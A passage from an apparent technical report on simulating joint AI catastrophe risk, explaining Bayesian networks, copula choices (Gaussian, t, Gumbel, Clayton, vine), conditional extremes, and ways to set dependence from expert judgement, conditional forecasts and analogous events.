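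In each simulated year, the program can update the regime, draw the drivers, calculate the damage and then adjust the next year's probabilities. A market fall in one year could then lower spending on chips the next year and slow AI progress the year after. *GATE* links investment and progress in this way but does not include forced sales or defaults.

Some feedback reduces risk. For example, a limited accident may lead governments to regulate before a catastrophe happens. Suppose unregulated AI has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, which gives a 9.6% risk over ten years. If a smaller warning incident has a 20% chance of happening each year, and the rules adopted after it halve the yearly risk from then on, the ten-year risk falls to 7.0%. If the yearly chance of a warning incident is only 5%, the ten-year risk is 8.6%.

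In this model, fewer small incidents lead to more catastrophes because governments act later. But frequent incidents may also be a sign of poor safeguards, which would make catastrophes more likely too. A realistic model would let the quality of safeguards affect both small incidents and catastrophes, and would also include governments' regulatory response to incidents.

Regulation also has economic effects. Fitch lists it among the possible triggers of a fall in AI shares, along with disappointing revenues, competition and job disruption. In Zandi's crash scenario, harm from AI and the government's response to it hold back productivity. A single law passed after a serious incident could therefore make later safeguard failures less likely, slow AI progress and start a market fall.

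Other feedback makes a shock grow. Insurers might stop covering AI after a disaster, as they stopped covering terrorism after the September 11 attacks, when construction projects froze and airlines grounded planes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that in the worst case, a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew. A model that counted only the direct damage drawn from its fitted tail would understate such a loss by a factor of ten or more.

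Nagaraj and Lee represent chain reactions with a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. If every incident triggers n others on average, a single initial incident leads to a total of

1 + n + n² + ... = 1/(1 − n)

incidents, as long as n is below 1. The total is two when n is 0.5, five when n is 0.8 and ten when n is 0.9. At 1 or above, the average is infinite and only some outside limit can stop the chain. A small error in n can therefore matter more than a large error in the rate of initial incidents. The analyst should report results for several values of n, particularly if the best estimate is close to 1.

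### Drawing the links as a Bayesian network

A model with many causes is hard to check from its code, so analysts usually draw it as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each uncertain quantity is a node and arrows run from each cause to the quantities it directly affects. Each node has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes' values.

In the race example, arrows lead from the race to fast progress, the economic shock and failed safeguards. An arrow leads from each of these drivers to catastrophe, which occurs only if all three occur. The table shows the probabilities the analyst has to supply.

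| Node | With a race | Without a race |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 20% | 80% |
| Fast progress | 40% | 2.5% |
| Economic shock | 40% | 2.5% |
| Failed safeguards | 40% | 2.5% |

The joint probability of any combination is the product of one entry for each node:

P(race, progress, shock, safeguards) = P(race) × P(progress given race) × P(shock given race) × P(safeguards given race).

This takes seven separate probabilities: one for the race and two for each of the three drivers. Without assumptions about the causes, the same four yes-or-no quantities would need 15. If the analyst adds an arrow from the shock to fast progress, fast progress needs four probabilities instead of two, and the total rises to nine. The reduction is much larger in networks with dozens of nodes.

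The network also works backwards from evidence. An observer who sees fast progress should raise the probability of a race from 20% to

(0.2 × 0.4) / 0.1 = 80%.

The chance of an economic shock then rises from 10% to 32.5%. If the shock also occurs, the chance of a race is 98.5% and the chance that safeguards fail is 39%. The analyst can compare these updated figures with expert judgment. An expert who thinks safeguards would be no weaker after such a year disagrees with at least one arrow or number in the network, and discussing the diagram may reveal which.

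Arrows in a Bayesian network can't form a closed loop, so an analyst has to model feedback between investment and progress with separate nodes for each year. This year's investment affects next year's progress, which affects investment in the year after that. The diagram then shows how long the analyst thinks each effect takes.

The weakness of this approach is that the network omits any cause nobody has thought of. If two drivers have no arrow between them, directly or through other nodes, and no common cause in the diagram, the network treats them as independent. Leaving the race out of the example while keeping each driver at 10% would lower the result from nearly thirteen catastrophes in a thousand runs to one. The diagram would look simpler and perhaps more convincing, and nothing in it would show that a cause was missing.

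Including a race in the model doesn't fully solve this, because a race's effects may vary for reasons the analyst has missed. Suppose half of all races are mild and give each driver a 20% chance of occurring, while the other half are severe and give each a 60% chance. The average during a race is still 40%, and each driver still occurs in 10% of runs, but the probability of catastrophe rises from 1.3% to 2.2%. An analyst can check for this by holding the regime fixed and asking whether learning that one driver has occurred would change the probability of another. If it would, and nobody can identify the cause, the model needs a copula to represent the remaining dependence.

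## Choosing a copula for the dependence that remains

A copula can stand in for a shared cause that is unknown or too detailed to model. Suppose the analyst in the race example doesn't know that some races are mild and others severe, but judges that any two drivers coincide in 20% of races instead of the 16% that independence implies. A Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.26, applied only during races, reproduces the 20%. The probability of catastrophe is then 2.3%, close to the correct 2.2%.

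The copula should cover only the dependence that the causes in the model don't explain. The model without a race needed a correlation of about 0.5 between the three drivers. An analyst who added the race and kept the 0.5 in every run would count the race's effect twice and get a probability of about 3.5%.

### Drawing from a Gaussian copula or a t-copula

A Gaussian copula takes five steps. Lecture notes from TU Graz (2018) set out the first four, and the last one adds the marginal distributions:

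1. Write the correlations between the drivers' scores in a matrix R, with ones on the diagonal.
2. Find a matrix A that gives R when multiplied by its own transpose. Most statistical software has a function for this, called the Cholesky factorization.
3. In each run, draw an independent standard normal number Z for each driver and calculate the scores X = A × Z.
4. Convert each score into a percentile with Φ, the standard normal cumulative curve.
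5. Find the value at which the driver's own cumulative curve reaches that percentile.

For three drivers with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the third step is

X1 = Z1

X2 = 0.5 × Z1 + 0.866 × Z2

X3 = 0.5 × Z1 + 0.289 × Z2 + 0.816 × Z3.

If the computer draws 1.5, 0.4 and −0.2, the scores are 1.50, 1.10 and 0.70. These correspond to the 93rd, 86th and 76th percentiles, so only the first driver passes its 90th percentile.

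A t-copula needs one more random number per run. After the third step, the computer draws W from a chi-squared distribution with ν degrees of freedom (the sum of ν squared independent standard normal numbers) and divides every score in the run by S = √(W/ν). The fourth step uses the cumulative curve of a t distribution with ν degrees of freedom instead of Φ.

Suppose ν is 4 and S is 0.5. The scores in the example double to 3.00, 2.19 and 1.40, which correspond to the 98th, 95th and 88th percentiles, so two drivers are now above their 90th percentiles. S is 0.5 or lower in about 9% of runs. In those runs every score moves further from zero, which makes joint extremes more common at both ends of the distributions.

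The factorization fails if the correlations contradict one another. For example, if two drivers each have a correlation of 0.9 with a third, their correlation with each other must be at least 0.62. An analyst who fills in the matrix one pair at a time can easily break this rule.

### How often the extremes coincide

The next table shows the probability that one driver is in its worst 10%, 1% or 0.1%, given that the other is.

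| Copula | Worst 10% | Worst 1% | Worst 0.1% | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, correlation 0.5 | 32% | 13% | 5% | 0% |
| t, 10 degrees of freedom, correlation 0.5 | 35% | 20% | 14% | 8% |
| t, 4 degrees of freedom, correlation 0.5 | 38% | 29% | 26% | 25% |
| t, 4 degrees of freedom, correlation 0 | 16% | 9% | 8% | 8% |

The limit is the tail dependence coefficient λ. For a t-copula with correlation ρ, Manner and Segers (2009), in *Tails of correlation mixtures of elliptical copulas*, give the formula

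λ = 2 × t_(ν+1)(−√(ν + 1) × √(1 − ρ) / √(1 + ρ)),

where t_(ν+1) is the cumulative curve of a t distribution with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. With ν at 4 and ρ at 0.5, this is 2 × t_5(−1.29), or 25%. As ν rises, the t-copula approaches the Gaussian copula and λ approaches zero.

The choice of copula matters most when the individual drivers are rare. In the three-driver example, where each driver has a 10% chance of occurring, replacing the Gaussian copula with a t-copula with 4 degrees of freedom raises the probability of catastrophe from 1.6% to 2.1%, a smaller increase than a modest change in the correlation would produce. If each driver instead had a 1% chance, the same replacement would raise the probability from 0.04% to 0.14%, more than tripling it.

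The two drivers in the last row of the table have a t-copula with zero correlation, but they are still dependent because they share S. When one is in its worst 1%, the other is about nine times as likely as usual to be in its own worst 1%. An analyst who wants some drivers to be independent of the rest has to leave them out of the t-copula.

The t-copula generally fits financial data better than a Gaussian copula with a fixed correlation. Mashal, Naldi and Zeevi (2003), in *Extreme events and multi-name credit derivatives*, fitted a t-copula to almost two years of daily returns on the 30 stocks in the Dow Jones Industrial Average. They found the best fit at 13 degrees of freedom and firmly rejected the Gaussian copula. At a correlation of 0.5, 13 degrees of freedom give a λ of only about 5%, so using 4 degrees of freedom would be pessimistic for those stocks.

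Small samples can't show which copula is right. Staudt (2010), in *Tail Risk, Systemic Risk and Copulas*, fitted copulas to 23 years of losses on four kinds of business insurance in Texas. A Gaussian copula and a t-copula with the same correlations fitted equally well. The average loss in the worst 5% of cases, measured on an index, was 1.30 with the Gaussian copula and 1.35 with the t-copula.

The figure changed more, rising to 1.50, when Staudt replaced Pearson's correlation with one derived from Kendall's tau, which depends only on ranks. Kendall's tau is the probability that two randomly chosen years (or runs) rank both drivers in the same order, minus the probability that they rank them in opposite orders. For Gaussian and t-copulas, it converts to a correlation by ρ = sin(π × tau / 2). One unusual year had pulled Pearson's correlation between two of the lines down to −0.10, while Kendall's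 tau implied 0.25. An analyst should check for such distortions before considering the degrees of freedom.

### Drivers that crash together but don't boom together

Gaussian and t-copulas make two drivers as likely to reach extreme highs together as extreme lows, which is wrong for some pairs. For example, AI share prices and the supply of loans for data centers might both collapse in a panic but peak at different times.

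The Gumbel and Clayton copulas can represent this. For two percentiles u and v, they are

Gumbel: C(u, v) = exp(−[(−ln u)^(1/a) + (−ln v)^(1/a)]^a), with a between 0 and 1

Clayton: C(u, v) = (u^(−θ) + v^(−θ) − 1)^(−1/θ), with θ above 0.

The Gumbel copula links high values more strongly than low ones, with a tail dependence of 2 − 2^a at the top and zero at the bottom. The Clayton copula links low values more strongly, with a tail dependence of 2^(−1/θ) at the bottom and zero at the top. In the next table, every copula has a Kendall's tau of one-third, and bad outcomes are high values for the Gumbel and low values for the Clayton.

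| Copula | Both in worst 10%, given one is | Both in worst 1% | Limit | Both in best 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, correlation 0.5 | 32% | 13% | 0% | 13% |
| t, 4 degrees of freedom, correlation 0.5 | 38% | 29% | 25% | 29% |
| Gumbel, a = 2/3 | 46% | 42% | 41% | 7% |
| Clayton, θ = 1 | 53% | 50% | 50% | 2% |

The Clayton copula is easy to simulate when θ is 1. In each run, the computer draws one exponential random number V shared by all the drivers and a separate one, E, for each driver, then sets each driver's percentile to V / (V + E). A very low V pulls all the percentiles down together. If high values are the dangerous ones, the analyst uses one minus each percentile. Forgetting this step would cut the simulated chance that a second driver is in its worst 1% when the first is from 50% to 2%. Kendall's tau would be the same either way, so checking it would not reveal the mistake.

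Theory also gives a reason to use the Gumbel copula. It is an extreme-value copula, a type that arises when each variable is the largest of many independent observations. The survey *Extreme-Value Copulas* (2009) therefore describes this type as appropriate for the dependence between rare events. The argument suits a driver such as the worst cyberattack of the year better than the speed of AI progress, which is not a maximum of many observations.

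### What each copula costs in parameters

A Gaussian copula needs a correlation for every pair of drivers, and a t-copula also needs the degrees of freedom. The simplest Gumbel and Clayton copulas need only one parameter for any number of drivers, but they give every pair the same dependence.

| Copula | 3 drivers | 20 drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 3 | 190 |
| t | 4 | 191 |
| Gumbel or Clayton | 1 | 1 |
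| Vine, with one parameter per pair | 3 | 190 |

The t-copula uses one degrees-of-freedom value for every pair of drivers, even if market falls and bank failures reach extremes together and another pair doesn't. In *The t Copula and Related Copulas*, Demarta and McNeil constructed a grouped version, which allows different degrees of freedom for different groups of drivers, and a skewed version for drivers whose good and bad extremes behave differently.

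Vine copulas are more flexible because they build the dependence between many drivers from copulas for two drivers at a time. With three drivers, the analyst might choose one copula for AI progress and the economic shock, another for the shock and safeguards, and a third for progress and safeguards given the size of the shock. The joint density is the product of the three marginal densities and the three copula densities. Each copula can come from a different family, so one pair can have tail dependence while another has none.

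With 20 drivers, a vine has 19 copulas that link drivers directly and 171 that apply after conditioning on other drivers. The analyst also has to choose the order in which to link the drivers. Assuming independence in all 171 conditional copulas leaves 19 to specify, a realistic number for a model built on judgment.

Most vines also rely on the simplifying assumption that a conditional copula stays the same whatever the value of the driver it is conditioned on. In the example, progress and safeguards would be as strongly linked in a deep recession as in a boom. Nagler (2024), in *Simplified vine copula models*, says this assumption has divided specialists. Nagler argues that simplified vines, like all models, are approximations, and that they are useful. But an analyst who expects a crisis to change how other drivers are linked should make the crisis a regime with its own copula.

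### A correlation that varies between runs

An analyst who can't decide on a correlation can draw it at random. Manner and Segers studied what this does to joint extremes. For each level u, the probability that one driver is in its worst share u, given that the other is, becomes the average of that probability over the possible correlations:

λ(u) = average of λ_ρ(u) over ρ.

λ_ρ(u) rises faster and faster as the correlation ρ goes from 0 to 1. High correlations therefore add more to the average than low ones take away, so a varying correlation gives more joint extremes than a fixed one with the same mean. The next table compares two fixed copulas with a Gaussian copula whose correlation is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8.

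| Copula | Worst 10% | Worst 1% | Worst 0.1% | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, correlation fixed at 0.5 | 32.4% | 12.9% | 5.4% | 0% |
| Gaussian, correlation 0.2 or 0.8 | 36.7% | 20.5% | 13.5% | 0% |
| t, 10 degrees of freedom, correlation 0.5 | 34.9% | 19.7% | 14.0% | 8% |

The varying correlation has no tail dependence in the limit, but it behaves much like the t-copula at every level in the table. For events with a one-in-a-million chance, the conditional probability is still about 5%, roughly ten times the figure for a fixed correlation. Manner and Segers prove that λ(u) falls to zero more slowly than any power of u if the correlation can come arbitrarily close to 1. They call this "near asymptotic dependence" and consider such a copula virtually indistinguishable from one with true tail dependence.

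This makes λ a poor target for a modeler. In one test, Manner and Segers generated samples of 1,000 observations from a Gaussian copula with a strongly varying correlation, then fitted a t-copula with a fixed one. The fitted model overstated the conditional probability at the 1% level by an average of only 3 percentage points, but it overstated λ, whose true value was zero, by 30 points. It is better to compare copulas at the level of rarity that matters for the decision.

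Their results for real markets are less uniform. In six of 11 pairs of stock indices or currencies, the best-fitting t-copula became practically Gaussian once the correlation could vary. For UK and US shares, the model with a varying correlation gave a 42% chance that one market would suffer a once-in-a-century monthly fall if the other did, compared with 14% for a t-copula with a fixed correlation. But the varying correlation gave the lower figure for falls this rare in nine of the 11 pairs, including the Dow Jones and Nasdaq indices, where it was 13% against 32%. Models that fit the same ordinary data can therefore give severalfold different probabilities for the rarest joint events.

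For AI scenarios, one advantage of a random correlation is that an analyst can explain "the correlation might be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8" to an expert more easily than "the copula has 10 degrees of freedom". In the three-driver example, a Gaussian copula whose correlation is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8 gives a catastrophe probability of about 2.25%, compared with 1.6% when the correlation is fixed at 0.5.

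If the correlation is fixed but unknown, the program should draw it once per run and keep it for every simulated year. Drawing a new value each year would let high and low correlations average out within a run, which would understate how much the number of joint disasters varies between runs.

### Starting from one extreme driver

Another approach begins with a single extreme event and asks what the other drivers would then do. Heffernan and Tawn introduced this conditional-extremes model in 2004. It first converts all drivers to a common scale on which tail probabilities fall exponentially. When the first driver has a high value x, the second is

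y = α × x + x^β × Z.

Here α sets how far the second driver follows the first, β sets how the spread around that value changes as x grows, and Z is a random remainder whose distribution doesn't depend on x. To estimate the model, the analyst takes the cases where the first driver exceeds a high threshold, fits α and β, and keeps the remainders. The simulation then draws a value of x above the threshold, picks one of these remainders, calculates y, and converts both drivers back to their original scales.

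If α is 1 and β is 0, the second driver keeps pace with the first however extreme the first becomes, which is tail dependence. If α is between 0 and 1, the second driver also rises but falls further behind as the first increases. *Bayesian Uncertainty Management in Temporal Dependence of Extremes* (2015) gives α = ρ² and β = 1/2 for a Gaussian copula with positive correlation ρ. A correlation of 0.5 therefore gives an α of only 0.25.

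The model's main advantage is that it can represent both tail dependence and dependence that fades in the tail. *Penultimate Analysis of the Conditional Multivariate Extremes Tail Model* (2019) points out that many extreme-value models can represent only tail dependence. Heffernan and Resnick object in *Limit laws for random vectors with an extreme component* that one widely used class can't distinguish fully independent drivers from those whose dependence fades in the tail. The difference between these two kinds of drivers can be large in a simulation, even though λ is zero for both.

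Researchers have applied the model to heatwaves, coastal flooding and river floods that hit many places at once, according to *Some benefits of standardisation for conditional extremes* (2022). Climate scientists call disasters caused by several hazards together compound events. Suppose a town floods only if the river and the sea both pass certain levels, and each has a 1% chance of doing so in a year's worst storm. If the two are independent, the town floods once in 10,000 years on average. With a Gaussian copula and a correlation of 0.5, it floods once in about 770 years, and with a t-copula with the same correlation and 4 degrees of freedom, once in about 350. An engineer who had to protect the town against a once-in-1,000-years flood would therefore need to build defences under either of these copulas, but not under independence.

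*Extremal Characteristics of Conditional Models* (2022) shows that, at the most extreme levels, the model can misestimate how quickly joint extremes become rarer, because it describes the average and spread of the second driver but not the tail of its remainder. The model also needs many observed extremes. River gauges can supply them, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes. An analyst could still use the model to summarize many runs of a detailed economic simulation, for instance to describe how far AI investment falls in the runs with the worst market crashes.

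### Mikosch's objections

In *Copulas*, Mikosch (2006) doubted that copulas deserved their popularity. His main complaint was that people choose copula families for mathematical convenience, and that "the rationale for their applications is murky". He thought an analyst should use whatever joint distribution suits the problem, without separating the marginals from the dependence.

The objection applies to the t-copula, because dividing every score by the same S assumes a common shock that hits all drivers with equal force. Mikosch questions whether that is reasonable even for financial risks, and it is harder to defend for AI progress, a market crash and failed safeguards. He is equally critical of using extreme-value copulas for data that don't come from an "extremal mechanism", such as taking the largest value in each year. He doesn't explicitly criticize copulas for leaving out causes,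 but his reasoning supports putting known causes into the model first.

Mikosch also objects that tail dependence coefficients describe only pairs. Infinitely many joint distributions of three or more drivers share the same coefficients for every pair, so matching those coefficients doesn't guarantee the right probability that all the drivers go wrong together, as the race example showed.

He also objects, as Donnelly and Embrechts do, that copulas are essentially static. A simulation can use lasting regimes and feedback to link one year to the next, and use the copula only for the dependence that remains within each year.

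In their published reply, *Discussion of 'Copulas'*, de Vries and Zhou (2006) reported that most of the discussants agreed with Mikosch when he first presented his argument at a conference in 2005. De Vries and Zhou did not necessarily disagree, but they defended separating marginals from dependence as useful in economics and argued that the problem at hand should motivate the choice of copula.

Much of Mikosch's criticism concerns fitting copulas to data, where an error in the marginals can distort the estimated dependence. An analyst simulating AI scenarios with no joint data isn't fitting anything, and separating the marginals from the dependence is then useful because the analyst can change the dependence while holding the marginals fixed and see how much the result changes. But without data, nothing can correct a copula chosen for convenience. The analyst should be able to give a reason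 for the choice, such as "a panic would hit both markets, but a boom in one wouldn't lift the other", and should try a second copula when the reason is weak.

### Perrier's simulation of AI in a supply chain

*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) proposes using copulas to measure how AI changes the risk of a whole process instead of testing each AI system alone. It also uses Markov chains, in which a system moves between states such as "operational" and "major failure" with probabilities that depend on its current state.

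Perrier demonstrates both methods on an invented supply chain with three stages: forecasting demand, picking goods in a warehouse and delivering them. One version uses no AI, another uses it only for picking and a third uses it throughout. AI usually makes a stage faster or more accurate but adds a small chance of a bad failure. For example, the average picking time falls from 10 units to 8, with a 2% chance of a fat-tailed delay. The copula method joins the stages with a Gaussian copula and adds up the results. The thresholds in the next table differ because the two methods measure the total on different scales.

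| | Copula: total above 30 | Copula: average of worst 5% | Markov chain: total above 100 | Markov chain: average of worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 17% | 50 | 4% | 130 |
| AI for picking | 11% | 45 | 6% | 166 |
| AI throughout | 5% | 63 | 11% | 211 |

With the copula, using AI throughout makes moderately bad totals less common and the worst ones worse. With the Markov chain, it makes both worse. The results differ because the inputs differ, and Perrier assumed all the inputs. He chose the rare AI failures, the correlations and the probabilities of moving between states, and the simulation calculated the totals from them. The paper doesn't print the correlation matrix or the transition probabilities. The exercise therefore assumes, rather than finds, that AI produces a heavier tail.

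One of the inputs also doesn't work as Perrier intended. The rare "large" forecasting error averages 3.7, while the ordinary error has a standard deviation of 10 and so an average size of about 8. The "large" error is therefore usually smaller than the ordinary one. Forecast errors can also be negative, and the reported averages match a plain sum of the three stages, so a large negative error lowers the total and looks like good performance.

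Perrier suggests filling gaps in the data by asking a language model for made-up outcomes and fitting the distributions to them. In the example prompt, the forecasting system is usually accurate "but occasionally produces large outliers", so a tail fitted to the model's answers would mostly reproduce that assumption.

The framework's most useful idea is to replace one stage's marginal distribution at a time and compare the whole system before and after. An analyst could use the same method in an AI scenario model to test a better safeguard or a slower rate of progress. But Perrier didn't run a version with independent draws or a t-copula, so we can't tell from the results how much of the risk comes from dependence. Finding out would take two more runs of each supply chain with the same marginals.

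## Setting dependence without data

Perrier had to invent the correlations in his supply chain. Anyone who simulates AI catastrophes has the same problem, because no past events exist from which to estimate how often extremes coincide. Gomes (2026), in *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product*, found the same lack of data in a narrower field. Gomes treats the seller of a capped AI subscription as a kind of insurer, because light users pay for heavy ones, and considers what happens if a fault makes everyone a heavy user at once. Records of such faults are too few to fit a tail-dependence parameter, and Gomes concludes that borrowing from similar events, such as cloud outages, "is the only path".

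An analyst can also ask experts, collect conditional forecasts, or write scenarios and weight them. There is little evidence about how accurate the resulting numbers are for joint extremes.

### Question formats and their accuracy

An analyst can ask an expert about the same dependence in several ways. *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017) reviews the main ones. The table shows the answers an expert should give for two independent drivers, and for two drivers that have a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.5.

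| Question | Independent | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| What is the correlation between the two drivers? | 0 | 0.5 |
| If one is above its median, how likely is the other to be above its own? | 50% | 67% |
| If one is in its worst 10%, how likely is the other to be in its own? | 10% | 32% |
| How likely are both to be in their worst 10%? | 1% | 3.2% |
| Of two random cases, one has the higher value of driver 1. How likely is it to have the higher value of driver 2 as well? | 50% | 67% |
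| If one is at its 90th percentile, at what percentile do you expect the other? | 50th | 69th |

The question about two random cases needs a population to draw them from. It works for the height and weight of students but makes little sense for an event that can happen only once, such as the arrival of AI that can do all research.

In *Assessing dependence* (2000), Clemen, Fischer and Winkler ran two experiments comparing six methods of asking people how two quantities are related. According to Werner and colleagues, the participants were business students with some training in statistics, and the pairs included height and weight, and share prices and stock indices. Asking directly for a correlation gave the most accurate answers. These answers also varied less and didn't contradict each other mathematically, and participants found them less difficult to give. Asking for conditional probabilities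 ranked fourth for accuracy and among the worst for consistency. Asking about both quantities being high or low together gave the least accurate answers, which often implied impossible correlations.

Other studies are less favorable to asking experts for correlations directly. Werner and colleagues cite one concluding that even trained statisticians struggle to judge a correlation from a scatterplot. In another, 14 experts judged the links between sulphur dioxide emissions and fine particles in Alabama. The three most accurate experts gave correlations directly, but those who gave conditional probabilities were more accurate on average. The two groups worked with different versions of the model, so the experiment didn't show which format is best.

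An analyst can average the estimates from several formats. Clemen and colleagues found that this can improve one person's estimates, and Winkler and Clemen (2004) found that adding experts and adding methods can both help, with diminishing returns.

Experts would probably do worse on AI scenarios than these results suggest. The students had seen thousands of people of different heights and weights, but nobody has seen safeguards fail during an economic crisis and rapid AI progress. The most accurate format also yields only a correlation, which doesn't determine how often extremes coincide, and a catastrophe model needs that information most. An analyst should therefore ask experts about both the middle of the distribution and the tail.

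For Gaussian and t-copulas, the answer to the median question depends only on the correlation ρ:

P(one above its median, given that the other is) = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

An answer of 67% implies a ρ of 0.5. The tail question then helps to choose the copula. At the same correlation, a Gaussian copula and a t-copula with few degrees of freedom imply answers for the worst 10% that are too close for most experts to tell apart. The copulas differ more in the worst 1%, but experts have less experience to base an answer on.

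### Converting a conditional probability into a correlation

In the three-driver example, an expert might say that if one driver is in its worst 10%, another is too 32% of the time. The conversion takes three steps:

1. Multiply 32% by 10% to get the probability that both are in their worst 10%, which is 3.2%.
2. Find the score that marks the worst 10%. On the normal scale it is 1.28.
3. Find the correlation at which two normal scores both pass 1.28 with a probability of 3.2%.

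The last step has no simple formula, but statistical software can calculate the joint probability for any correlation. The probability rises with the correlation, so the program can try values until it finds the right one, which is 0.5 here. The next table gives other answers and the resulting probability of catastrophe if every pair of drivers has the same correlation.

| Second driver in its worst 10%, given that the first is | Gaussian correlation | All three drivers occur |
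|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0.1% |
| 17% | 0.2 | 0.4% |
| 27% | 0.4 | 1.1% |
| 32% | 0.5 | 1.6% |
| 39% | 0.6 | 2.2% |
| 56% | 0.8 | 4.1% |

An expert who can't decide between 27% and 39% is therefore uncertain about the probability of catastrophe by a factor of two. That is much smaller than the 16-fold error from assuming independence, so even a rough answer is useful.

The correlation implied by an expert's answer depends on the copula. A t-copula with 4 degrees of freedom gives 38% at a correlation of 0.5, so an answer of 32% would imply a correlation below 0.5. If an analyst converts the answer with one copula and then simulates with another, the simulation will not reproduce the expert's answer.

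### Correlations that contradict each other

Clemen and Reilly (1999) describe how to use a Gaussian copula to combine judged correlations and separately judged marginals into a joint distribution. The method requires a judgment for every pair of drivers, and judgments that are each reasonable may be impossible together.

An expert might put the correlation of fast AI progress with an economic shock at 0.8, its correlation with failed safeguards also at 0.8, and the correlation between shocks and failed safeguards at zero. But the first two answers, r12 and r13, limit the third to the range

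r12 × r13 ± √((1 − r12²) × (1 − r13²)) = 0.64 ± 0.36,

or 0.28 to 1. With a correlation of zero, some combinations of the drivers would have a negative variance. For example, take the shock's score plus the safeguards' score minus 1.4 times the progress score. Its variance would be

1 + 1 + 1.96 − 2 × 1.4 × (0.8 + 0.8) = −0.52.

No real quantity has a negative variance, so a correlation matrix that implies one is invalid. Such a matrix is not positive semidefinite, which means that at least one of its eigenvalues is negative. The analyst can check for this with one line of code before running a simulation.

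There are several ways to repair the matrix, and they lead to different risks.

| Repair | Progress and shock | Progress and safeguards | Shock and safeguards | All three occur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink all correlations by the same proportion | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 1.0% |
| Set the negative eigenvalue to zero and rescale | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.03 | 1.1% |
| Keep the first two answers and raise the third as little as possible | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.28 | 2.1% |
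| Take the third answer to mean "no link apart from AI progress" | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 3.5% |

Software can make the first two repairs automatically, but both weaken the links the expert may have been most sure of. The last row is often closer to what an expert means. Someone who says shocks and safeguards are unrelated may be thinking only of direct effects and forgetting that fast progress would make both more likely. Their correlation is then 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and catastrophe is more than three times as likely as after an automatic repair.

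The analyst should therefore show the expert the contradiction and ask which answer to change. The analyst can also prevent contradictions by asking first about one driver's links to the other two, and then how strongly the other two would still be linked if the first were held fixed. Any correlation between −1 and 1 in answer to the second question is consistent with the earlier answers. But Werner and colleagues warn that experts find such questions harder as the list of conditions grows.

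### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast answers a question such as "If AI progress is fast, how likely is a severe economic shock by 2030?" Carlsmith's six premises are forecasts of this kind. Conditional forecasts suit a simulation because a modeler can enter them directly into the probability table of a Bayesian network, without a copula.

The forecaster should also answer the question for the case where progress is not fast. The two answers have to agree with the overall probability:

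P(shock) = P(fast) × P(shock if fast) + P(not fast) × P(shock if not fast).

In the three-driver example, if the chance of a shock is 32% during fast progress, it must be 7.6% otherwise to keep the overall probability at 10%. A forecaster who leaves the second figure at 10% raises the overall probability to 12.2%, perhaps without noticing.

Averaging several forecasters' conditional probabilities can also mislead. Suppose one forecaster gives fast progress a 2% chance, and a shock a 10% chance if progress is fast. Another gives 18% and 50%. If the analyst weights the two forecasters equally, the probability of fast progress is 10%, and the joint probability of fast progress and a shock is the average of 0.2% and 9%, or 4.6%. The probability of a shock given fast progress is then 46%, whereas the simple average of the two conditional answers is 30%. The second forecaster's conditional answer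 should count for more because fast progress would be evidence for that forecaster's view. An analyst who has only the average answer to each question can't make this correction.

The accuracy of conditional forecasts is hard to check because a forecast can be scored only if its condition occurs. If each condition has a 10% chance, about nine in ten questions will never be scored. Distinguishing a true rate of 32% from one of 20% takes about 60 scored forecasts if the outcomes are independent, which would require about 600 questions. Questions about near-term events, such as whether AI companies will cut safety testing if their share prices fall, could be scored sooner, but accuracy on those questions may not carry over to questions about catastrophes.

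Forecasters' disagreements about AI can also be far larger than the differences caused by question format. Carlsmith and Soares judged the same argument step by step and arrived at probabilities of about 5% and 77%. Better question wording is unlikely to resolve a disagreement that comes from different views of how AI will develop.

A conditional forecast also doesn't show why two events are linked. The forecaster may expect fast progress to cause the shock, or may take fast progress as a sign of a race that makes shocks likely. If the simulation already includes a race, the analyst should ask for the probability of a shock during a race, with and without fast progress. The analyst then needs to add only the difference between these two probabilities to the model.

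### Borrowing dependence from similar events

Gomes suggests cloud outages, software supply-chain attacks and faulty model releases as analogues for AI catastrophes, but gives no figures for them. The paper's main simulation draws 10,000 subscribers independently. Each pays $50 a week, and together they cost the seller about $300,000 a week. In the worst 1% of weeks, costs average $311,000, well below the seller's income of $500,000.

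A shared fault would change that result. If a faulty release doubled everyone's use in one week out of a hundred, the average cost in the worst 1% of weeks would be close to $600,000, and the seller would lose money in those weeks. A simulation that assumes independence can't produce such a week in any realistic number of runs. Modelers could estimate how often shared faults occur from an analogue, such as records of how often a software update has caused trouble for most of a provider's customers.

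A dependence estimate borrowed from another setting is of little use unless the mechanism is the same. Data on cloud outages can show how often firms that share a provider fail together, so an analyst could reasonably use them for the part of a model in which many firms depend on one AI system. The links between the three drivers need a different source, because outages give no information about whether fast AI progress makes an economic shock more likely.

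Users also have to be equally concentrated in both industries, or the analyst has to adjust for the difference. Suppose outages happen only when one provider fails, and each failure affects all its customers. If 30% of firms use the provider, and firms choose providers independently, the chance that a second firm has an outage when the first does is 30%. If 60% use it, the chance is 60%. Applying a figure from the less concentrated industry to the more concentrated one would therefore halve the estimate of that chance.

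A cloud provider can often reverse a bad update within hours, but stolen data or a released pathogen can't be recalled. A record of short outages may therefore give a fair estimate of how many firms an AI fault would hit at first, but a very poor estimate of the total damage. Attacks through the software supply chain are a better analogue than outages for safeguard failures, because an attacker who finds a flaw in a shared component will deliberately use it against many targets.

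Terrorism insurance offers a way to estimate joint losses without setting a correlation. For the hypothetical radioactive car bomb in Atlanta, the US government gave insurers the same location, explosive and wind direction, and asked each for its likely losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. All the answers describe the same event, so adding them gives a joint loss. An AI version could ask insurers what they would owe if one named model failed for a week. The answers would show how losses combine in that event, but not how likely it is.

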